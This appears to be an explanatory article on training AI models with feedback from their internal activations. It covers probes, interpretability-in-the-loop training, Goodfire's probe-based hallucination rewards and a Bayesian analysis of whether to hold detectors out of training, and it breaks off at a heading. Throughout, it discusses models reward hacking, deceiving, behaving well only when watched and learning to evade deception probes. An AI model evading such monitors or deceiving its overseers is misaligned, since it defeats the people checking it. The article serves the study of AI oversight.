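# Training AI models with feedback on their internal computation

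## What it means to give feedback on a model's internal computation

To train an AI model, developers have it answer a question or write a program. A person or another program grades the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make similar results more or less likely. The grade nearly always depends on what the model produced. Feedback on internal computation is a largely experimental practice in which part of the grade comes from measurements made inside the model while it works. A developer might lower the grade when the model's internal state resembles the state that accompanies lying or when it uses more computation, or raise the grade when people can follow the model's inner workings. AI safety researchers disagree about whether anyone should train models this way.

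### The same answers for different reasons

Suppose two models judge whether a computer program is safe to run. One analyses the program and reports what it finds. The other estimates what the human reviewer will conclude and reports that. On every program simple enough for the reviewer to judge correctly, the two models give the same answer and earn the same grade. Their answers differ only where the reviewer is wrong, and if such cases appear in training, the model that copies the reviewer's mistake gets the higher grade.

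In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a pair of question-answering systems like this, attached to an AI that guards a diamond. The two systems get the same scores in training even if the human graders never make mistakes, so the data cannot determine which one a developer gets. The same problem arises beyond honesty. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a deep network can learn many patterns that fit its training data equally well, and that developers may have to supply extra information to choose among them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write of the general situation that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

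*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument, applied to testing rather than training. Two hypotheses about a model, θ and θ′, are equivalent under a test if they assign the same probability to every set of results D that the test could yield: P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′). No rule that uses only the results can then distinguish θ from θ′, although the two may predict quite different behaviour outside the test. The theorem concerns models that can detect signs of a test and behave accordingly. Good results from such a model show that it belongs to a class of candidates that all comply under test conditions, but not which member of the class it is. Much of this follows directly from the definitions, and the paper does not conclude that behavioural tests are useless. It concludes that distinguishing such candidates requires information besides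 inputs and outputs. Whether a model's internal state supplies that information is a separate, empirical question.

### Layers, losses and rewards

A neural network calculates its output in stages called layers. A language model receives text as lists of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer and passes on new ones, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers each layer computes are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next. The weights are the multipliers that the layers apply. They change during training and stay fixed while the model answers.

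To train a network, developers define a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad. For a model learning to predict text, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient, works backwards from the output layer by layer. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

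Reinforcement learning is for the many cases where nobody can write down the right output in advance, but somebody can grade an output once it exists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many trials it learns a sensible rule for what to do in each situation, called a policy. With a language model, the situation is the user's prompt, the action is usually the whole response, and the reward is a number that scores the response, often produced by a second model trained to predict human preferences.

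Data and rewards don't fully determine what a model learns, as with the two program-checkers. Strong optimisation can also cause behaviour nobody intended, such as repeated text or sudden switches of language. Developers handle both problems with regularisers, which are terms in the training loss that give some models a lower loss than others that fit the data equally well. In reinforcement learning, Lambert writes the general form as the reward minus a weighted penalty.

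The most common regulariser in this kind of training is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

score = reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(probability under the new model) minus log(probability under the reference model), taken over outputs that the new model generates. Suppose only two responses are possible. If the reference model gives each a probability of 50% and the new model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If the reference model gives them 99% and 1% and the new model gives each 50%, it is 1.61. The divergence is large when the new model often produces something the reference model almost never would. Two models with quite different activations but the same output probabilities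 have a divergence of zero, so a KL penalty is not itself feedback on internal computation.

### A probe and its score

The simplest tool for examining a network's internal computation is a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version as a way to study what each layer contributes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run the original network on examples with known labels, record the activations at some layer, and train a second classifier to predict the labels from them. The labels in that literature were typically linguistic, such as parts of speech. Researchers now also use probes to detect conduct. *AgentDecept* (2026) evaluates linear probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation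 by AI agents, using activations from one layer of a language model.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that while a model writes an answer, one of its layers has the activation (2, 1), and that a probe for deception has the weights 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. Its raw score is

1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 1

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), converts this into a probability of 0.73 that the answer is deceptive. Say that the ordinary loss on this answer is 0.40, and that the developer adds the probe's output with a weight of 0.5. The total loss is

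0.40 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.77

Because the probe is now part of the loss, the gradient runs through it. The probe's part of the gradient with respect to the two activation numbers is about (0.15, −0.10), so the loss falls if the first number shrinks or the second grows. Backpropagation carries this gradient back to the weights of the earlier layers. If training moves the activation to (1, 1.5), the raw score drops to −1, the probability to 0.27 and the total loss to 0.53, even if the answer's wording has not changed.

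We can't tell from these sums whether the model has stopped deceiving or deceives exactly as before, with activations that the probe no longer picks out. When training leaves an unwanted behaviour in place but the detector stops flagging it, the result is usually called obfuscation.

A developer can instead use the same probe in the reward. Suppose a model writes two solutions to a programming task. Solution A gets a grade of 1.0 and has a probe reading of 0.73, while solution B gets a grade of 0.8 and has a probe reading of 0.27. If the developer subtracts half the probe reading from the grade, A's reward is 0.635 and B's is 0.665, so training makes solutions like B more likely. No gradient passes through the probe, so the training algorithm receives information about which solutions scored better but no direct information about which way to shift the activations. The essay *It Is Reasonable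 To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* counts both arrangements as using a model's internals in training, along with direct edits to the activations during training and schemes that retrain the probe at intervals.

An internal reading is any score or description that someone computes from a model's activations. A probe's output is one example, and some newer tools produce sentences in English. A detector is an internal reading used to flag an unwanted property such as lying. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* uses "interpretability-in-the-loop training" for any setup in which an internal reading feeds into the loss or the reward. In the discussion under the essay, its author allows that the reading could in principle come from a team of people who pause the model after every step, study its state for a week and write down a number from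 0 to 10.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it when answering. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information alone.

### Content, cost and form

Training signals from inside a model differ in what they measure. The probe in the example measures content, which is what the model represents, such as whether its current statement is false. This kind of signal is meant to measure the property a developer cares about directly, so it works only if the measurement is accurate.

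A signal can instead measure how much the model computes, regardless of what the computation is about. An internal-cost penalty is a regulariser that penalises this amount. Developers can apply one by counting operations, without interpreting any activations. Its connection to honesty is indirect. If the program-checker that models the reviewer and the one that simply reports its findings are otherwise tied, the penalty favours whichever computes less. That is the honest one only if modelling the reviewer takes more computation, an assumption that can be false even when the computation is measured exactly.

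Feedback on the form of a computation concerns whether people can read it. The goal is mechanistic transparency, which means that people can restate how the network works as an algorithm they understand. Barez and colleagues list several training methods with this goal under "interpretability by design". Some of them push towards sparsity, in which most of a network's weights, features or attention links are zero, so that each part has few connections to trace. Training for readability does not favour honest models over dishonest ones, because a fully readable network could still produce lies. It helps only when somebody reads the network and acts on what they find.

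The categories group methods by purpose more than by formula. A penalty on the number of active units in a network might be meant to save computation, to make the network easier to understand, or both. But evidence about one purpose does not carry over to another. For example, an experiment in which a model learned to evade a deception probe has little bearing on whether sparse networks are easier to understand.

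Feedback on a model's internal computation is different from feedback on its written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This text is an output, produced token by token through the model's last layer like any other, and it can omit or misdescribe the computation behind it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes the current convention as being that training on behaviour is acceptable, training on the chain of thought is bad, and hardly anyone bothers with the internals. The essay finds no fundamental reason to treat behaviour and internals so differently, and argues that whether they should be treated differently depends on facts nobody has yet established.

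The border between outputs and internals is also not perfectly sharp. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* acknowledges that a linear probe on a network is mathematically the same as a small extra output attached to one of its layers. In practice, a probe differs from an ordinary output in that the network's answers do not pass through it.

### Karnofsky's proposal

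*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) is an early and fairly plain statement of the idea. Karnofsky imagines a company that expects it could build enormously consequential AI within a year, and asks what the company could do to make the system safe. By default, the company would reinforce whatever looks like good behaviour to a supervisor. But supervisors make mistakes, and each mistake can reward the model for exploiting the supervisor's weaknesses. For example, a model might write code that quietly corrupts the development environment so that its work appears to perform better than it did, and earn a higher grade.

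Karnofsky calls the remedy "accurate reinforcement" and lists several ways to achieve it. The company could split hard tasks into pieces that a supervisor can check, set AI systems to argue against each other, give supervisors as much as possible of what the model knows, or put far more effort into each grade. It could also use the model's internal state, rewarding the model when an examination of that state suggests it is being honest and penalising it when the examination suggests it is not. He points to the ARC report for sketches of how this might work.

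By honesty he meant only "giving non-deceptive answers to relatively straightforward questions", but he still saw two obstacles to training it. Nobody had a clear way to compare a model's answer with what the model knows, or a known procedure for training a model to give non-deceptive answers rather than answers that appear non-deceptive to the most sophisticated human judges. The second obstacle is the problem of the two program-checkers again, because even perfect grades don't settle how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. He therefore saw internal state as more than another way to get the grades right, and suggested that reinforcement based on it could do more to train the right property itself.

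A footnote widened the proposal to properties that only correlate with a model's internal state, giving a penalty on computation time as an example. Signals about the amount of computation and signals about its content were therefore introduced together, although they rest on different assumptions. Karnofsky was tentative throughout. He described the ability to read a model's internal state as very limited at the time, and he thought such readings might prove more useful for testing models than for training them. His essay is also not independent support for ARC's ideas, since he credits much of its content to conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ARC report, and the researcher Carl Shulman. The ARC report presented its regularisers along with arguments that they were still insufficient.

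Opinion has since divided on whether training on a detector yields honesty or obfuscation, and on whether internal readings are accurate enough to build on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argue that training against a detector teaches a model to evade it, and Mowshowitz calls this "the most forbidden technique". *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues for testing this experimentally. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire are developing methods for training on model internals under the name "intentional design", though in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* they agree that the techniques are immature and probably do not belong in the most advanced models yet. For penalties on computation, the open question is whether dishonesty takes more computation than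 honesty.

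## The case for using internal readings in training

Developers can reward a model for a correct answer but have no comparable way to reward it for the reasons behind the answer. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, emphasises this gap in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026). He expects that making models safe will involve training them for strange situations where good behaviour is hard to define exactly. He suggests that some goals may be much easier to specify using the model's internals. His examples include "Did it do something for the right reasons?" and whether a model behaved well only because it knew that someone was training or watching it.

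Of the two program-checkers, the one that copies the reviewer presumably represents the reviewer's likely verdict somewhere in its activations. If a probe could detect this, a developer could favour the honest checker even on programs where both write the same report. Nanda argues that the possible benefit justifies the research, though he does not show that such a probe exists and writes that the field has no lie detectors he trusts.

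He also answers the objection that a probe is an imperfect measure of what developers want. He writes that "everything we do in model training involves taking some proxy for desired behavior" and then optimising it. A human rating is a proxy for helpfulness, and a set of software tests is a proxy for working code. Models learn to exploit both, yet developers still use them, so imperfection alone can't rule out probes. The choice depends on how badly each measure degrades when models are trained against it, and what a developer loses when it does.

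Critics reply that developers would lose their held-out check on the finished model. In the discussion under his essay, Nanda answers that "internals" covers many different tools, and that training against a linear probe might leave other ways of reading the model intact. He doesn't know whether it would, and he isn't sure that using internals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm.

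### Three routes into training

During training, a developer can use an internal reading in the loss, in the reward, or to edit the activations. In the formulas below, h is the activations, p(h) is the output of a probe that gives high values when an unwanted property seems present, and λ is a weight the developer chooses.

A developer who puts the probe in the loss minimises

loss = task loss + λ × p(h)

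By the chain rule, the probe's contribution to the gradient is

λ × (∂p/∂h) × (∂h/∂weights)

The factor ∂p/∂h lists how much the probe's output changes with a small change in each activation. In the earlier example, multiplying this factor by λ gave (0.15, −0.10).

With the probe in the reward, the formula looks similar:

new reward = reward − λ × p(h)

Here the algorithm never computes ∂p/∂h. It makes a response more likely when its new reward is above the average and less likely when it is below.

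Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, work out where this leads if training also includes a KL penalty with weight β and runs to its optimum. Writing π₀ for the reference model's probabilities and s for the score that the developer subtracts, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(response) × exp((reward − λ × s) / β)

In the earlier programming example, solution A has a grade of 1.0 and solution B has a grade of 0.8. If the reference model assigns them equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal model without the probe writes A about 7.4 times as often as B. When the developer subtracts half the probe's reading, the rewards become 0.635 for A and 0.665 for B, and the optimal model writes B about 1.35 times as often as A. The formula assumes that a given text always gets the same score, which is not true if the probe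 reads activations from a model whose weights are changing.

Bhalla and colleagues use the formula to explain how training teaches models unintended behaviour. People choosing between two answers may favour both accuracy and cheerfulness, so a reward fitted to their choices contains a term for each. If the developer can measure cheerfulness inside the model, subtracting that measurement from the reward cancels the cheerfulness term and leaves the rest, which the researchers call "explaining away" a concept. The terms separate cleanly only when the concepts are statistically independent, and accuracy and a confident tone, for example, may well not be.

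The remaining route leaves both loss and reward alone and edits the activations while the model trains. Let v be a direction of length 1 that corresponds to some concept. The developer can remove the concept or add it:

removal: h′ = h − (h · v) v

addition: h′ = h + α v

Suppose h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product h · v is 2, so removing the component of h along v gives (0.8, −0.6). Adding v with α = 1 instead gives (2.6, 1.8). The later layers then compute from the edited vector h′, and training adjusts the weights so that the model performs well with the edit in place. The developer stops applying the edit when training ends.

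Any of these arrangements can use a fixed probe or direction, or one that the developer refits as the model changes. Nanda expects refitting to make a technique more effective, but he also worries about it more than about using a fixed probe. Against a fixed probe, a model may shift its representations in a way that a newly trained probe can still read. He argues that repeatedly refitting the probe puts pressure on "the property of being probeable" itself. One commenter was unconvinced, because a model that has shifted its representations once in a readable way might keep doing so.

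### Intentional design and "not fighting" gradient descent

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, proposes intentional design, which means examining what each training example is about to teach a model and letting the developer accept some of it and reject the rest. He calls this "giving gradient descent a choice". A person could make the choice with a remark in plain English, or a second language model could make it for every example by consulting a written constitution. This would replace what McGrath describes as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and hope that the evaluations catch whatever went wrong.

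His example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, called features, many of which researchers can label in words. For each feature, Goodfire multiplies its strength at each token by the inner product of its direction and the gradient there, then averages over the text. This estimates how much the text would affect each feature. The resulting list of labelled features includes arithmetic and pirate speech, along with oddities such as transitional phrases that begin with "So".

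McGrath reports that deleting only the pirate directions from the gradient fails. The training texts still contain pirate speech, and predicting it still lowers the loss, so the model finds another way to represent it. He concludes that a developer should avoid pushing against what the model would learn from the data, a principle he calls not fighting gradient descent, or "not fighting backprop".

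Nanda gives a more exact condition, based on gradient descent's tendency to learn whatever is easiest. If a model can do well on its training data only by getting round an intervention, the intervention has to withstand the full pressure of training. If the model could do equally well by learning something the developer wants, getting round the intervention only has to be harder than learning that alternative. Training on pirate texts offers no such alternative, because every example rewards pirate speech. But one exists in many cases of bad generalisation. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in many unrelated situations, although the data didn't require it to.

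Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method that Nanda helped to develop, finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to an unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning. The model then has to fit the data without relying on the concept, so it tends to learn the narrow lesson in the data but not the broader one. Nanda says the method "seems to somewhat work".

Preventative steering, also from 2025, does the reverse. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. During fine-tuning, the researchers add the vector for a trait they don't want. If that trait is flattery, the added vector already makes the model flattering, so flattering examples in the data put little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. When the researchers remove the vector at the end, most of the trait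 disappears too. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as another case of explaining away, and they extend the method by also steering *against* traits they want the model to learn more strongly.

Bhalla and colleagues compared steering with reward changes on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. To give the model five traits, including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in one training stage and the preferred answers to 5% of the prompts in the next. The model learned all five. They then repeated the second stage with one of four countermeasures: steering the activations, subtracting a concept score from the reward, filtering out the tokens that expressed the trait, or adding a prompt that explicitly asked for it. The countermeasures substantially reduced the traits, although filtering was less reliable for diffuse ones.

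This is decent evidence that developers can keep a model from learning part of what a dataset teaches. It is weaker evidence that they need internal readings to do so, because the added prompt requires no access to activations and was among the more consistent methods. The researchers had also planted the traits, so they knew what to look for. *Anatomy of Post-Training* also looks for unplanned effects, and reports that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, made a model easier to persuade to abandon its safeguards. McGrath says current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

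### Starting before the model can deceive well

The online essay *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* offers a different reason for optimism. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at some programming tasks during reinforcement learning, and a probe flags 16 of them for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The essay argues that the probe was accurate when training began, so something inside the model caused it to fail in very few of the other 16 attempts. Training then strengthens whatever produced the unflagged attempts, which was nearly always honest work.

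The essay predicts the opposite result when gradients pass through the probe. Reward hacking probably depends on circuits throughout the network, while the probe reads a single direction. Gradient descent would therefore shift that direction slightly, because this is faster than rebuilding the circuits.

In the discussion that follows, the author favours applying this training early, arguing that good motivations may be "sticky" once they form and that a smarter model would be harder to correct. Early on, a model has had little practice at deceiving, so few of its attempts involve misconduct that the probe misses, and reinforcement learning can only select from attempts the model makes. If honest work keeps earning more reward than deception throughout, training might never produce a skilled deceiver. The author concedes that this reasoning probably fails against a superintelligence that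 is actively thinking about how to subvert the probe.

The optimistic argument also needs a large enough penalty. Suppose that 32 attempts consist of 16 hacks that the probe catches, one hack that it misses and 15 honest attempts. Hacks get a grade of 1.0 and honest attempts 0.8, and the probe reads 0.73 on the caught hacks and 0.27 on everything else. The reward is the grade minus λ times the probe reading. With λ at 0.5, the caught hacks get 0.635, the honest attempts 0.665 and the missed hack 0.865, for an average of 0.656. The missed hack exceeds the average by 0.21 and the 15 honest attempts by a combined 0.13, so the one missed hack gets more reinforcement than all the honest work. With λ at 1, the honest attempts exceed the average by a combined 1.86 and the missed hack by 0.32, and the argument holds. Even then, the missed hack gets the highest reward of the 32 attempts, so its share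 could grow if training continues for long enough. Experiments with lie and harm detectors can test whether this happens in practice.

### Rewards from a model's own features

The most developed example of the approach comes from Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers and to correct the ones it makes. These false claims, usually called hallucinations, are expensive to train against because somebody has to check each one.

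The researchers first had Gemma write four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, identified nearly five million claims in the answers and found 23% of them unsupported. Gemma then had to keep, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the graded corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions succeeded.

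The researchers used these labels to train four probes on the activations of the original Gemma. The first locates claims in a text, and the second estimates whether a claim is a hallucination. The third estimates whether a correction has resolved the error, and the fourth does the same for retractions. All four probes are small attention networks, which are more complex than the linear probe in the earlier example.

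Reinforcement learning then repeated the following steps:

1. The model in training, called the student, writes answers to a batch of questions.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answers, and the first two probes use its activations to flag claims with a hallucination score of at least 0.7.
3. The student writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and in each one it stands by the claim, corrects it or retracts it.
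4. The frozen copy processes these responses, and the matching probe estimates the probability that each correction or retraction succeeded.
5. That probability becomes the reward, subject to some checks on the text. An unreadable response earns −0.2, and a vague one, or one that stands by the claim, earns nothing. The researchers also multiply the rewards for retractions by 0.65, because retracting is easier than correcting.
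6. The algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more likely, with a small KL penalty.

Training ran for 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and that having Gemini check everything would have cost about $344,000.

Their headline result, a 58% fall in hallucinations, is for the trained model working together with the probes. The first two probes scan the text as the model writes it. When they flag a claim, the model drafts 32 responses, the other two probes help to choose one, and the system inserts it into the answer before the model continues. The untrained Gemma, without the probes, made about 17.5 hallucinations per answer. The table, calculated from the paper's full results and formulas, shows how far that number fell under three arrangements.

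| Arrangement | Change in the model itself | Effect of inline corrections on later text | Direct fixes | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with monitoring, one draft | 0% | 26% | 5% | 31% |
| Trained model with monitoring, one draft | 10% | 35% | 12% | 57% |
| Trained model with monitoring, best of 32 drafts | 10% | 35% | 13% | 58% |

Monitoring alone reduced hallucinations by 31%, more than half of the headline figure. Most of that reduction came indirectly, because the model makes fewer false claims in the text that follows a correction. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, puts this effect at 24.9% for the untrained model, slightly below the 26% in the table. With one draft in both cases, training added another 26 percentage points. Running the trained model without the probes reduces hallucinations by 10%, from about 17.5 per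 answer to 15.8.

The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't achieve that 10% by saying less. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But when the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the trained model almost never stood by it, while the untrained model did so between 29% and 44% of the time. This happened because standing by a flagged claim never earned any reward. As a result, the trained system needlessly corrected or retracted about one true claim per answer. The formula for the total counts these mistakes against it, but the total doesn't show them separately. In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken correction disrupted everything that followed. Asked about a real Supreme Court case, for example, the model said it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written.

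One of the comparisons is directly relevant to Nanda's claim that some things are easier to specify inside a model. The researchers had the untrained Gemma draft 256 responses to each flagged claim, then picked the best one. The selected response resolved the error 34% of the time when the probes helped to choose it, and 22% of the time when Gemma's own written ratings replaced the probes. An earlier attempt to train on Gemma's ratings had made it hallucinate more. So the activations seem to carry information that is missing from Gemma's written ratings. But the correction probe was trained on nearly half a million graded examples, while the written ratings used none, so some of the advantage may come from those labels.

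The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma on the data they had used to train the two reward probes. With monitoring, this produced a total fall of 39%, which suggests that reinforcement learning used the labels more effectively than simple imitation did. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded all these results, so its mistakes may have affected both the training and the evaluation. The researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

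### What a frozen copy can and cannot supervise

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy to stop the student from learning to evade them, and they conclude that it worked. In their experiment, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the student than evading the probe. The precaution also changes what kind of feedback the student gets. Write h₀ for the activations of the frozen copy, whose weights never change. Setting aside the checks on the text, the reward is

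reward = p(h₀(text))

and the student's own activations appear nowhere in it. The student affects its reward only by writing different text. Two students that write the same things with the same probabilities earn the same average reward, however different their internal computation.

An ordinary reward model has this property too. A commenter under Nanda's essay points out that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the last layer of a network. Goodfire's version reads earlier layers of a copy of the original student model, and was trained on web-checked labels instead of human preferences. It takes little compute and is apparently a good reward model, but it grades text.

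A frozen copy therefore can't distinguish the honest program-checker in Nanda's first argument from the one that copies the reviewer if both write the same report. It computes the same activations for both, so both get the same reward. The reading describes the student's own processing at the start of training, when the student and the copy are identical, but it becomes a less reliable description with every update.

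Running the probe on a frozen copy also limits what the experiment shows about obfuscation. The student gains no reward by changing its activations if its words stay the same, so the usual incentive to obfuscate is absent. Goodfire makes the same point, explaining that the student learns to produce "tokens that score well on the probes". The student could still learn to write corrections that score well on the probe without succeeding. Gemini's grades indicate that this was not the main effect over 360 steps, but Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might change that.

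Goodfire also found that the reward probes still worked on the trained student. When it used the probes to choose among 32 drafts, the chosen responses resolved about 55% of the correctly flagged errors, whether the probes read the student's activations or the frozen copy's. Goodfire takes this as an encouraging sign that developers can train with some interpretability techniques and still use them for monitoring. The result shows that this amount of training left the relevant representations largely in place. But the reward gave the student no incentive to change them, so the result is only weak evidence about a student whose own activations determine its reward.

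When the probe reads the student's own activations, two students that produce the same words with different activations can receive different rewards. A developer needs this to supervise a student's reasons. The same property also lets a student increase its reward by changing only its activations, so training can reward evading the probe.

### Who is interested

Nanda says that he, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and the safety organisation FAR are among those who have worked on training with internals, and that his team at Google DeepMind is interested. He doesn't expect the largest developers to adopt it soon, because changing their highly optimised training systems would be "a massive pain". Others in the discussion disagree, and one estimates the change would take a few days at most.

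Goodfire has the clearest commercial stake. It announced intentional design alongside a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution. One critic in the discussion under Nanda's essay suspects that investors on that scale expect Goodfire to help train the most advanced models. Nanda doubts it, because perhaps five companies would be customers for that work and each could rebuild the methods itself. He thinks companies that fine-tune open models are a more likely market. Some of Goodfire's work already uses open models. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models together with their training data, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used its materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes.

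In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will examine its models from within the company. OpenAI describes the main objective of Goodfire's work as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026).

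That description fits a company that wants to train on internal readings no better than it fits one that wants to understand its models. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata's much-discussed post of October 2026, which the news site Newsroom America (2026) summarises, is about how readable neural networks already are, not whether anyone should use the readings in training.

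## The case for keeping internal readings out of training

Critics of training on internal readings often value the readings as highly as supporters do, but the two sides disagree about when a developer should use them. Before a developer releases a model, someone must judge whether it is safe, and good behaviour is weak evidence if the model might be behaving well only to pass the evaluation. A reading of the model's activations could provide better evidence, but critics argue that a developer who has trained on the reading can no longer rely on it.

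### Selecting for what the detector misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in June 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He didn't say how large each of the two effects is, and much of the later disagreement is about that.

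Penalising a model for what a detector finds inside it can produce a model that evades the detector. *The Story So Far*, an explanation on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a developer who wants an AI to make hiring decisions without regard to race. The developer finds the concept of race inside the AI and penalises the AI for using it, while still rewarding it for completing its tasks. If information about race helps with those tasks, the highest-scoring model is one that keeps using the information in a form the detector doesn't pick up. Training moves towards whatever scores best, so it can produce such a model even if the model never intends to escape detection.

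Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule in 2025, which *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes. An AI produces an output X by some method M, and developers can examine M with a technique T. He argues that they should train only on X, never on M or T, because they use T to detect misbehavior. If they train on T, "you will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on". The rule applies however the reading enters training, and however many other techniques the developer keeps out of training.

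Karnofsky was less categorical. He thought internal readings might be more useful for testing than for training, because if training has never penalised a model for its internal state, the first examination will probably reveal any problems that exist, unless the model is so capable that it anticipates the examination and prepares for it. He also thought the risk of training on readings might be manageable. In a footnote, he suggested that developers could train with fairly basic tools and use more sophisticated ones to check whether the model's behaviour and motives had improved.

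### What a pass is worth

A hypothetical example illustrates what a developer could lose by training on internal readings. Suppose a training method produces a deceptive model 20% of the time, and a detector catches 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 of the 200 deceptive ones and 760 of the 800 honest ones would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 780 chance of being deceptive, or about 2.6%.

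Now suppose the developer trains on the detector, and the share of deceptive models falls to 15%, but the detector catches only 10% of them. Out of 1,000 models, 135 deceptive ones and about 808 honest ones pass, so 14% of the models that pass are deceptive. Fewer models are deceptive than before, but a model that passes is more than five times as likely to be deceptive as one that passed before this training.

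The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* applies to this choice. Written in terms of deception, it is

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of deceptive models that pass ÷ share of honest models that pass)

Training on the detector changes both factors. It is worthwhile if it improves the first by a larger proportion than it worsens the second. In the table, the detector always flags 5% of honest models.

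| Use of the detector | Models that are deceptive | Deceptive models it catches | Chance of deception after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 20% | 90% | 2.6% |
| Trained on | 15% | 10% | 14.3% |
| Trained on | 15% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Trained on | 5% | 60% | 2.2% |
| Trained on | 2% | 10% | 1.9% |

If training reduces deception only to 15%, it is worthwhile as long as the detector still catches about 86% of deceptive models. At 5%, the detector has to catch just over half. Below about 2.4%, training is worthwhile even if the detector no longer catches anything. So a developer who was sure that training on a reading nearly eliminates deception could reasonably give up the check. But it is hard to see how the developer could become sure, because the obvious way to measure the improvement is with the detector, which training may have made unreliable.

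Keeping a detector out of training matters less if the detector is poor. If it caught only 30% of deceptive models to begin with, a model that passed would have a 15.6% chance of being deceptive with the detector held out. That is slightly worse than the 14.3% chance after training on the detector, shown in the table's second row. These figures don't establish whether today's tools are good enough to be worth holding out.

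The calculation also assumes that the developer acts on a failure. In the first case, 22% of models fail. A company that would release a failed model anyway, perhaps because it can't afford another training run, would do better to train on the detector, because the chance of deception is then 15%, compared with 20% if it keeps the detector for testing. Karnofsky wanted developers to treat a bad result as a sign that their methods aren't working. He thought they should look for fundamental improvements and warn others rather than penalise the behaviour and carry on.

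### Throwing a model away

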